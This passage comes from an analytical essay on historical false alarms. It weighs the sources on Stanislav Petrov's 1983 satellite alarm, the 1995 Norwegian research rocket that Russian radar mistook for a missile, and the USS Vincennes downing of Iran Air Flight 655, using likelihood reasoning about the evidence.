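The explanation that sunlight reflected off clouds caused the alarm is an inference. Podvig, citing Votintsev's memoir, reports that the official commission found that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting. The two explanations are compatible, because reflected sunlight would have caused an alarm only if the software mistook it for rocket exhaust. The Soviet response also fits the cloud explanation. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a fixed position over the Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection that caused a false alarm on one satellite would be unlikely to cause one on the other.

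Petrov also blamed reflected sunlight, but some of the details he gave Libak twenty years later are doubtful. He remembered a light flashing on the map at a base on the American east coast, although the Minuteman fields were far inland. He also recalled that just before midnight the line between day and night ran through the middle of the United States, but it was then about four in the afternoon on the east coast, and the whole country was in daylight.

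### Petrov's post and his orders

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a secret military settlement south of Moscow. He was stationed on a mezzanine overlooking a control room the size of a gymnasium, where 80 technicians and 40 officers were on duty, according to the Sun Journal. He was deputy head of an analysis department and had written the instructions for the technical staff. He was not a regular duty officer and was standing in for a colleague that night.

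Three higher command posts stood between Petrov and the political leadership. His centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which combined satellite and radar information. That post sent the warning, with its own assessment, to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which passed it to the General Staff. Petrov could not launch anything himself, because only the General Staff could start the procedure for retaliation.

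Sources disagree about what Petrov's orders required. According to Forden and colleagues, his centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, says he only had to report the alarm, because analysing it was the job of the command post above him. According to WGBH, Petrov told the BBC that no rule set how long he could think before reporting a strike.

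The alarm began with a siren and the word "launch" on a screen. The system then reported two more missiles, then another two, and the message changed to "missile strike", according to Imbrie and Buchanan in *Hitting the Books*. Petrov told Libak that he picked up the direct line to the command post of the early-warning army and stammered that this was insane. The officer there replied that he could see the alarm too and told Petrov to do his job. This suggests that his superior expected him to assess the warning. By Petrov's estimate, he and his crew had eight to ten minutes.

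### His reasons for calling the alarm false

Petrov's most famous reason for judging the alarm false was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He expected an American first strike to be massive, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to destroy much of the United States in return.

The value of this clue depends on how often a real attack would have looked so small. Suppose one attack in twenty would begin with five or fewer visible launches, and half of all false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05/0.5, so the count reduces the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. These figures are invented, and nobody had any experience from which to estimate the first. Petrov's premise that a real attack would be larger came from military doctrine and his view of American intentions.

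The United States could have launched a small strike to kill the Soviet leadership or to blind the radars before a larger attack. The Oko satellites watched only the missile fields, so they would not have detected a simultaneous launch from submarines. In either case, Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack would have led him to dismiss one. The low count became stronger evidence of a false alarm as the minutes passed without a sixth reported launch, since even a massive attack might have begun with only a few.

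The small number of missiles was a better reason to wait than to call the alarm false. Five missiles could have killed a great many people but could not have destroyed the Soviet nuclear forces, so the Soviet Union had less to lose by delaying its response than it would have had in a massive attack. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident.

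Petrov also distrusted the satellite system. It had entered service only in December 1982, and Chatham House reports that 12 Oko satellites had already failed and that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. His doubts were reasonable because the system's poor record made any given alarm less likely to be real, but an unreliable system can still detect a real attack.

Soviet radars had produced false warnings before. In January 1978 a unit commander ran training data on a live computer to show a visiting party official how it worked. The data simulated a Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In December 1982 radio noise from the sun triggered warnings at two radar stations, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity website. Petrov may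 not have known about these cases, since he told Libak that no false alarm had ever occurred in a serious situation. His distrust probably came from his own work on the computer.

That work also bears on a reason for Petrov's doubt that popular accounts often omit. According to Chatham House, the console rated the warning's reliability at "3", the highest level, and this made Petrov suspicious because he thought the system could not technically be so sure in those conditions. The reading was evidence of a fault only if a real launch would have produced a lower one, and an officer who did not know the system could not have judged that. More than 30 computer checks also confirmed the warning, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. If the checks all relied on the same misread signal, the later ones added little evidence to the first.

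Chatham House adds that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is hard to reconcile with the description by Forden and colleagues, in which satellites took turns watching the missile fields and the reflection depended on one satellite's position. If a satellite in a very different position had reported the same launches, Petrov would have had a strong reason to believe the alarm.

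Petrov's crew could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors. He had watched many American test launches and knew that a real missile appeared as a bright, funnel-shaped trail that grew longer. The operators saw no trail. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, but people rather than software interpreted it, so it could expose a software error. Of all Petrov's reasons, this one could best have distinguished a false alarm from a real attack at that moment.

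The strength of the missing missile trails as evidence against an attack depends on how reliably the operators could see a real missile. If they would see a trail in 80 per cent of real attacks and mistakenly report one in 5 per cent of false alarms, then seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, which reduces the odds of an attack to about a fifth of their previous value. The absence of five trails was not five separate pieces of evidence, because glare that hid one missile would probably have hidden the others too.

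Accounts of the picture are inconsistent. Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case the missing trails were weak evidence against a launch. According to the PIR Center article, Petrov said in some interviews that he was not allowed to use the operators' observations, and in others that their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide.

The radars could not have helped Petrov in time. They detected warheads only as these rose above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact, so they would have shown nothing for at least the first 15 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) and RFE/RL both list the lack of radar detections among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. But within the eight to ten minutes he had, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the lack of detections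 was not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Petrov said that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened. By then the radars should have detected any missiles, so the lack of detections was evidence that the alarm was false. This check had gaps because the Soviet Union never completed its radar network (Podvig, 1994).

### What a 50/50 judgment justified

Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at 50/50. If that was his estimate at the time, he was far less sure than his report suggested. A 50 per cent chance would not justify firing if firing requires a chance of at least two thirds, as in the earlier example, but it is more than enough to justify a precautionary step.

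If Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were even, and his job was only to assess warnings, he should have reported that he could not tell and let his superiors decide what to do. By calling the alarm false, he made part of that decision for them. He had a reason to do so if he expected them to accept whatever he said. He told the BBC that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it" (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). But if an officer dismissed every alarm with even odds, half of the alarms he dismissed would be real attacks. Petrov might also have given even odds only to convey how uncertain he had felt, without having estimated them that night.

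### What his superiors knew

In the popular version, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. The accounts closer to him describe something else.

| Account | What Petrov did | How far the alarm went without him |
|---|---|---|
| Libak | Telephoned his superior, then reported a false alarm | To the command post of the early-warning army |
| Podvig | Reported that he judged the alarm false | Apparently to the General Staff |
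| Forden and colleagues | Took no action | Possibly to the General Staff |
| PIR Center | Called after two minutes to say the computer had failed | Not stated |
| WGBH | Did not send the warning to his superiors | Not stated |
| *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* | Not stated | No further than the warning system's own command post |

In his statements to Libak and to the news agency TASS, which the PIR Center article quotes, Petrov said that he reported the alarm as false, which contradicts the popular story that he stayed silent. He could not have concealed the alarm, because the command post above him had already received it automatically. The popular story may come from his description of sitting frozen for a few seconds before he reached for the phone. It is true only in the sense that he did not confirm the attack.

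His figures of two minutes and eight to ten minutes may also be compatible, if he called after two minutes and had eight to ten minutes available. The sources do not show whether this is so.

The evidence that the alarm reached the General Staff is weaker. Forden and colleagues inferred it from Petrov's recollection that officers there seemed to be calling him for information. Podvig adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly and that some warnings went up the chain automatically. The GlobalSecurity list, however, states that a subsystem had failed but the warning system as a whole never issued a false warning. Both accounts could be true if the General Staff saw the satellite signal without receiving a formal warning. An automatic alert seems more likely than not. If so, Petrov was reporting to people who already had the alarm and telling them how to interpret it.

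The next morning, a senior officer promised Petrov a medal, but the investigating commission reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook properly. Petrov believed that the commission wanted a scapegoat, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's influential designers. He told Libak that he left the service a year later to care for his sick wife. According to the PIR Center article, the military discharged him for disclosing the incident, but this is hard to reconcile with the incident becoming public only in 1993.

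### How close it came to war

If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the Soviet response would have depended on whether leaders were prepared to launch on warning, before any warhead had landed. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting this policy. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) also lists launch on warning among the types of nuclear strike that emerged during the Cold War. But having this option does not mean that Soviet leaders would have used it in response to a warning of five missiles that no radar had confirmed.

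Podvig argues that Soviet leaders would almost certainly have waited. A high-level Soviet commission in the late 1960s recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with the missiles that survived, and planners rejected launch on warning. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time between radar confirmation and the first explosions.

In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would set up a call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself launch any missiles. The General Staff would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the early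 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire back while an attack was still in progress, but this also relied on detecting the first explosions.

Podvig's account is much more detailed than Blair's brief statement and draws on an interview with a Soviet weapons official and a book on Soviet nuclear command. It is still a reconstruction, and Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. Frightened leaders might have departed from the plan. Forden and colleagues report that, according to Russian experts, a launch under attack also required evidence of a massive strike, and five missiles did not amount to one. Some Western analysts thought a smaller attack would have been enough.

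The PIR Center article goes further and treats the whole incident as routine. It cites Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who said the satellites were still being tested and were not connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. However, Podvig describes Oko as already part of the warning network, as do Forden and colleagues. The military also set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister, which it probably would not have done for an ordinary malfunction.

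The preliminary command was the most serious step that Soviet leaders were at all likely to take. Like starting bomber engines, it was reversible but carried risks. It would have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. It might also have prompted an American alert, in a month when both sides were already suspicious. Petrov's report made the command less likely, though the officers above him would probably have rejected the alarm anyway once the radars detected no missiles.

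## The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected a rocket rising from northern Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. The rocket was real, whereas in the 1983 false alarm Soviet radars would have detected no missiles. The radar worked correctly, but the rocket was mistakenly identified as a possible American missile.

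The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin while the rocket was in the air.

### A rocket that Norway had announced

According to Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, the rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, 21 metres long and weighing about six tons. It took off from the Andøya range at 06:24 UTC (9:24 in Moscow), climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and fell into the sea near Spitsbergen after 23 minutes. Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but none as large.

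On 21 December the Norwegian foreign ministry had sent a letter to the embassies in Oslo. It named the type of rocket and gave the launch site, the areas where each stage would fall, and a launch window of 5 a.m. to noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February. The launch fell within that window. The letter did not give the rocket's size or maximum height. It also told the embassies they need not reply, so Norway could not tell whether anyone had passed the information to the radar crews. Higgins adds that Norway sent a notice to airlines and air traffic controllers, and broadcast the details on shipping frequencies on the day of the launch. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

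The letter announcing the launch probably reached the Russian government but not the radar crews, although the usual story is that it got lost. Yury Fokin, a Russian foreign ministry official, said that his ministry had passed the announcement to the defence ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. The defence ministry would not comment. Fokin was defending his own ministry, but he gave dates, and a government spokesman had already said on the day of the launch that Norway had fully informed Moscow. Alternatively, the crews may have known of a launch but expected another small rocket. The letter described a four-stage rocket whose last stage would fall about 1,800 kilometres north of the range, but perhaps nobody noticed that this made it different from earlier ones.

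### Why it looked like a Trident

Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains why the Russian computer identified the rocket as a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The radar's resolution was too low to measure the size of the rocket's stages, so it measured only their position and speed. It could detect only the third and fourth stages, which moved much like the first and second stages of a Trident. The rocket also shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would. The computer compared these measurements with its stored data and found a match.

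The rocket's path was also suspicious. Russian planners feared that an American attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high above the Earth, which would blind the radars and hide the missiles that followed. The Norwegian rocket seemed to be heading for a suitable place for such an explosion. In 1983 the small number of missiles had been a reason to doubt the alarm, but in 1995 a lone missile was consistent with the start of the attack that planners feared.

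Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said afterwards that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya. His estimate of the range is a little high but plausible, because a rocket that can climb 1,500 kilometres almost vertically can travel roughly 3,000 if aimed for distance. A missile with either range could have reached the capital.

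General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, boasted that three tracking stations had followed the rocket. Their agreement proved that something was flying but not what it was, because they would have detected a Trident missile just as reliably. Detection by another radar therefore could not have corrected the mistake. The officers needed evidence that would differ between a research rocket and a Trident, such as Norway's letter or the rocket's later path.

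### How the alarm moved up

*NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998), a speech by a US senator, includes David Hoffman's step-by-step account of the alarm from the Washington Post. Hoffman relied heavily on Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase. According to Devyanin, the radar operators knew their superiors might reprimand them for a false alarm. But they also remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. The missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

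This was an accurate report of what they knew, whereas Petrov had called the 1983 alarm false although he later put the chance of an attack at 50/50. In 1995, the duty general passed the report on because he preferred that to taking the blame for a disaster. When every officer in a chain finds it safer to forward a warning, its arrival at the top is weak evidence that anyone found it convincing.

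The alert then travelled through a communications network called Kavkaz to the three briefcases, which were with Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Kolesnikov. Each briefcase, known as a Cheget, is a terminal for following a missile and giving permission to fire. It cannot launch missiles, because the General Staff controls the launch. Hoffman writes that a Russian president who wants to fire before enemy missiles land has about eight minutes to decide.

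How the nuclear forces responded is less clear. Bruce Blair told Hoffman that they received a signal to increase their readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert, but "not a full strategic alert". According to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. These statements are compatible if the signal went no further than headquarters.

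Popular accounts add further claims. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that one of Yeltsin's commanders mistook the rocket's falling stages for extra warheads. It also states that Russian news did not report the incident for a week, but the Russian agency Interfax reported it the same day, so the page's other details need better support. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* adds that Russian submarines scrambled, a detail that is not in Hoffman's account of the alert.

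### What rests on Yeltsin's word

Yeltsin was the first to say that he had used the briefcase. On 26 January, at the start of a trip to Lipetsk, he told Interfax that he had used it for the first time the day before. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals, and that they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end", as The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* reported.

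Parts of Yeltsin's account cannot be right. He could not have followed the flight from the beginning, because the radar had to detect the rocket and at least two levels of officers had to forward the alert before it reached his terminal. He described the rocket as fairly small, although it was one of the largest Andøya had launched. He also said that the armed forces knew within a minute where it would come down. If so, there was nothing left to decide by the time he opened the briefcase, which would contradict the story of a president on the brink of war.

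Yeltsin also had a reason to exaggerate. The Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he suggested that somebody had launched the rocket to test Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. NATO's secretary general, Willy Claes, said the same day that someone in Moscow might be playing up the incident for internal political reasons, according to AFP's *Secretary General of NATO Says Moscow Might be Exaggerating Norwegian Rocket Launch* (1995). The armed services had motives too. Russia Matters cites an Izvestia report that the warning system's commanders wanted to show Yeltsin their value because the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over the system.

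The news reports from 25 January do little to support Yeltsin's account. They are evidence of confusion in Moscow, but not of a presidential conference during the flight. That afternoon, hours after the rocket came down, Interfax reported that Russian forces had shot down a missile. It withdrew the story about an hour later and blamed a senior military source, while government and military officials said they knew nothing of a shoot-down (The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*).

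Podvig writes that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the briefcases were active on 25 January. He draws on an oral history workshop, held in London for the twentieth anniversary of the launch, with Norwegians, Americans and Russians who had been involved in the 1995 event. The organiser describes the workshop in Pelopidas's *The closest we came to nuclear war*. Podvig also cites a 2014 message from Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. That would fit Yeltsin's statement only if the demonstration came before he spoke to Interfax.

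Devyanin and Sokov both say the alert reached the briefcases during the incident. Devyanin knew the equipment very well because he had designed it, but he was not a duty officer, and Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992. Either could have based his account on how the system was supposed to react and what Yeltsin had announced. Podvig's version is more likely, though a private message is weak evidence that the scene was staged.

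### Pry's reading and Podvig's

Pry argued in *War Scare* (1999) that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened the briefcase believing the threat was real and able to order a launch at once. Blair also saw reason to take the event seriously, explaining in PBS's *Russian Roulette* that American submarines sometimes patrolled the Norwegian and Barents Seas, and that their accurate missiles could reach Moscow quickly enough to kill the leadership. Russia therefore relied on its ability to launch its own missiles fast. Theodore Postol, a physicist who also studied the 1983 alarm, was worried that people had been on such high alert when there was no crisis.

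Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at 3 out of 10. The Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and its standard procedure, as in 1983, was to wait for nuclear explosions. Even with the briefcases active, Yeltsin and the generals could have sent only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, told Hoffman that there had been no danger. He thought civilised leaders might be unable to order a launch even on a warning of a massive attack.

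Pry's claim requires that Yeltsin opened the briefcase during the flight, which is doubtful, and that he came close to using it, for which there is almost no evidence. Hoffman, who took the incident very seriously, conceded that little is known about what Yeltsin said. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote in 2013 that he believed senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch, but no Russian participant has said so on the record.

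Podvig's argument also has a weakness, because a rule against responding to one missile is less reassuring if commanders believe that this missile will blind them to hundreds more. Early-warning satellites did give them a partial check. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) suggests that Yeltsin could probably see that no full-scale attack was under way. As in 1983, however, the satellites could have missed an attack from submarines.

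Podvig still takes the general danger of a misinterpreted warning seriously. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (Podvig, 2006), he argues that it is harder to guard against than an unauthorised launch or a technical failure. Safeguards can detect an unusual sequence of events, but after a misinterpreted warning everyone follows the same steps as in a real attack. His low rating for 1995 also depends on Soviet-era procedures. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that this has changed the basic practice.

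### What ended the alarm

Once a rocket's last motor burns out, its path depends almost entirely on gravity, so a radar that tracks it for a short time can predict where it will land. The Black Brant's fourth stage burned out 93 seconds after launch. Officers at the warning station later told Izvestia they had quickly recognised that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and was no threat. Wright estimates that it took about ten minutes to establish that the launch was not what it had seemed. A missile aimed at the Kola bases would have landed by then.

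Wright also credits the low tension between Russia and the United States, which made the officers sceptical. Chatham House notes that in 1994 Russia had agreed with the United States, Britain and China to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Good relations made an attack less likely before any radar data came in, but the tracking data were probably much stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that relations made an attack a tenth as likely as in 1983. If only one attack in a thousand would begin with a missile heading harmlessly out to sea, while nearly every research rocket from Andøya would do so, the track reduced the odds of an attack about a thousandfold. That reduction would have been smaller until the officers could also rule out a blinding explosion.

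Relaxed relations may have mattered more by making it easier to wait for those data. Podvig warns against relying on such relations, since they can deteriorate quickly and an alarming enough warning may change how leaders see the other side.

The evidence that Yeltsin's personal doubt was decisive is much weaker. NTI credits him with not believing the warning, and *Lessons from Andøya* (Trainor, 2016), an undergraduate thesis, credits his instinct and his trust in President Clinton. If Yeltsin first saw the briefcase in operation the day after the launch, his doubts had no effect. Even by his own account, he was watching a display that showed where the rocket was going.

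### Launch notification as a remedy

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but the agreement did not cover a scientific rocket from Norway. Norway sent its letter through ordinary diplomatic channels instead. It updated its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig.

In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket after notifying Russia. The same day, a spokesman for Russia's Strategic Missile Force announced that its sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* concluded that the foreign and defence ministries were communicating better and that the computers had apparently improved too. Better communication is plausible, but the conclusion about the computers does not follow, because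 operators who expect a research rocket can recognise it without better software. One launch without incident is also limited evidence of reform, since hundreds had passed without incident before 1995.

A launch notice helps because it comes from a source other than the radar, which cannot tell one rocket from another. The notice cannot replace tracking, since an attacker could announce a scientific launch as cover. Officers still have to compare the rocket's path with the announced one, and the impact areas in the Norwegian letter would have let them do so.

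In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for exchanging early-warning data, but eight years later they had not done so. Podvig argued that extra channels for real-time data were more likely to increase the risk of an accident than to reduce it. He preferred to keep all nuclear forces at low readiness, so that no government could launch quickly on a mistaken warning. Washington and Moscow have had dedicated centres for exchanging launch notices since the late 1980s. Norway and Russia still had no such link when Chatham House examined the incident in 2022.

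## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner's height, speed and civil transponder code, but the crew came to believe the plane was a fighter diving towards them. In the nuclear false alarms, by contrast, officers had correctly dismissed false attacks that appeared on their screens.

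Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reviewed his findings and disagreed about some of them.

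### The attack on the USS Stark

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), describes what happened.

On the evening of 17 May the Stark received a report from an American radar aircraft that an Iraqi fighter was about 200 miles away, flying south along the Saudi coast. The ship's own radar picked it up at 70 nautical miles. At 43 miles the radar operator noticed that the fighter's fire-control radar had locked on to the ship for about five seconds. He asked the tactical action officer, who directs a ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, for permission to send a standard radio warning. The officer told him to wait, because the fighter might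 change course. Crew members tried to inform the captain but could not find him.

The pilot fired an Exocet anti-ship missile from 22.5 miles away, which the crew first mistook for something on the surface of the sea. He locked on again and fired a second missile at 15 miles. The Stark sent its first warning when he was about 12 miles away, and the tactical action officer ordered the crew to arm the launchers for chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. The two missiles hit about thirty seconds apart, the first at 21:09, and killed 37 sailors.

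This was a miss, although the officer had some reason to wait, since Iraqi pilots had been attacking ships that served Iran. But a fire-control radar lock is much more common before an attack than on a routine flight, and a radio warning would have been a precaution with almost no downside. At 450 knots, the fighter took less than three minutes to get from the first lock to the point where the pilot fired.

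The Navy then revised its rules of engagement so that captains no longer had to wait to be shot at before firing. Crowe wrote that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. The lower threshold also made crews more likely to fire on a false alarm. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

### From take-off to launch

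On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. One gunboat fired at or near a helicopter from the Vincennes at about 9:45 Iranian time. The Vincennes, which had never been in combat, headed for the boats at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and the two ships opened fire at 10:13.

Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late. Accounts that put the take-off at 9:47 use a clock half an hour behind Iran's.

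The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar with computers and missiles (the USS Gettysburg had the same system in 2024). A naval laboratory in Virginia later extracted the data from the ship's tapes.

| Iranian time | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet, civil code | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
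| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civil code only | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The ship reports an approaching F-14 to the task force commander. One officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Two operators later recall that it was descending |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Later in this minute, reports of falling altitude begin |
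| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor later recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first of two missiles leaves the ship, 17 seconds after Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had told the task force commander that he would shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away unless it turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance.

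The radio warnings are the best evidence of what the crew could have known, because the ship recorded them. The operators sending them gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22. These figures matched the Aegis data, and anyone who compared the three altitudes would have noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

No recording of the crew's reports to Rogers inside the control room is available. The circuit that carried them was not on the investigators' list of channels the ship had taped, so accounts of their wording and timing depend on memory. Some of the details the crew remembered came from after the shooting. Fogarty found that one man's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling towards the sea. The tapes confirm this, as they recorded altitudes of 8,300 feet at 31 seconds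 and 6,500 feet at 41 seconds.

The ship reported that day that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet before the launch, flying at 445 knots and descending. Crowe then told the public that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour and flying outside the civil air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points.

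### Why the crew expected a fighter

Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. The patrols of 1 and 2 July had begun at about 10:30, close to the time the airliner took off. It was therefore reasonable to think that the aircraft might be a fighter.

Other information made an attack seem more likely. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a naval battle on 18 April, so the crew had a precedent for aircraft joining a fight at sea. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend and of Iranian pilots training for suicide missions. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was flying where it could have guided an attacker.

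The crew had much less information about airliners. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a week, but the task force did not send its ships a list of airline schedules until 28 June. The investigators counted ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, but several shared a flight number and departure time, which suggests six departures. Even so, civil departures probably outnumbered F-14 departures, although F-4 fighters also used the airfield.

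A crewman checked the flight schedule when the track appeared but found no match. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's late departure and confusion over time zones.

The crews' own experience suggested a different base rate. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. But crews mostly challenged aircraft that already looked threatening, so these figures are weak evidence of how likely an ordinary departure from Bandar Abbas was to be military.

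The task force's standing orders made this bias worse by requiring operators to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" until they had evidence that it was harmless. Crist ordered his staff to correct this rule after the shooting.

### A military code from another aircraft

The "F-14" label came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The airliner's transponder answered in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, with code 6760. Iranian F-14s were known to use code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send Mode II.

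According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the mistake probably happened in four steps:

1. As the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected its track and set his IFF display to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas.
2. The airliner flew towards the ship, but the reception area (the range gate) did not follow it. The operator had to move the gate by hand and left it where it was for almost 90 seconds.
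3. A layer of air near the sea was carrying radio waves unusually far that morning. It probably allowed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas to reach the ship.
4. The supervisor saw code 1100 while he had the airliner's track selected, and announced an F-14.

Aegis did not make this mistake. Its computer matched IFF replies to tracks and recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner.

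A Mode II reply from the approaching aircraft would have been almost conclusive evidence that it was military, but a reply from near the runway showed only that a military aircraft was at a military airfield. The display did not make clear where a reply had come from if the operator had forgotten to move the gate.

The source of the code is uncertain. Time reported that a C-130 transport plane at Bandar Abbas was suspected, but a C-130's code differs from an F-14's. Fogarty thought any military aircraft on the ground could have replied. He also noted that the C-130 sent code 11 in Mode I, which operators might have confused with 1100 in Mode II. But the plane did not take off until about the time of the missile launch, so that confusion better explains the crew's later memories than the first report of an F-14.

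Crowe thought the false identification made no difference, because the crew would still have assumed that an unknown aircraft was hostile. He pointed out that attackers could send a civil code or none. This is a good argument against clearing an aircraft just because it lacks a military code, but Crowe overlooked how the label affected the crew. Once they had heard "F-14", they had a specific enemy in mind and began addressing their warnings on the military radio channel to an "Iranian fighter".

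### Why the crew reported a descent

The control room's large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed. An operator had to select the aircraft's track and read its altitude on a small display at his own console. That display gave only the current altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two while following a gun battle.

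The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the aircraft's progress over an internal voice circuit. Crist noted that the coordinator's own display would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had read the range as the altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

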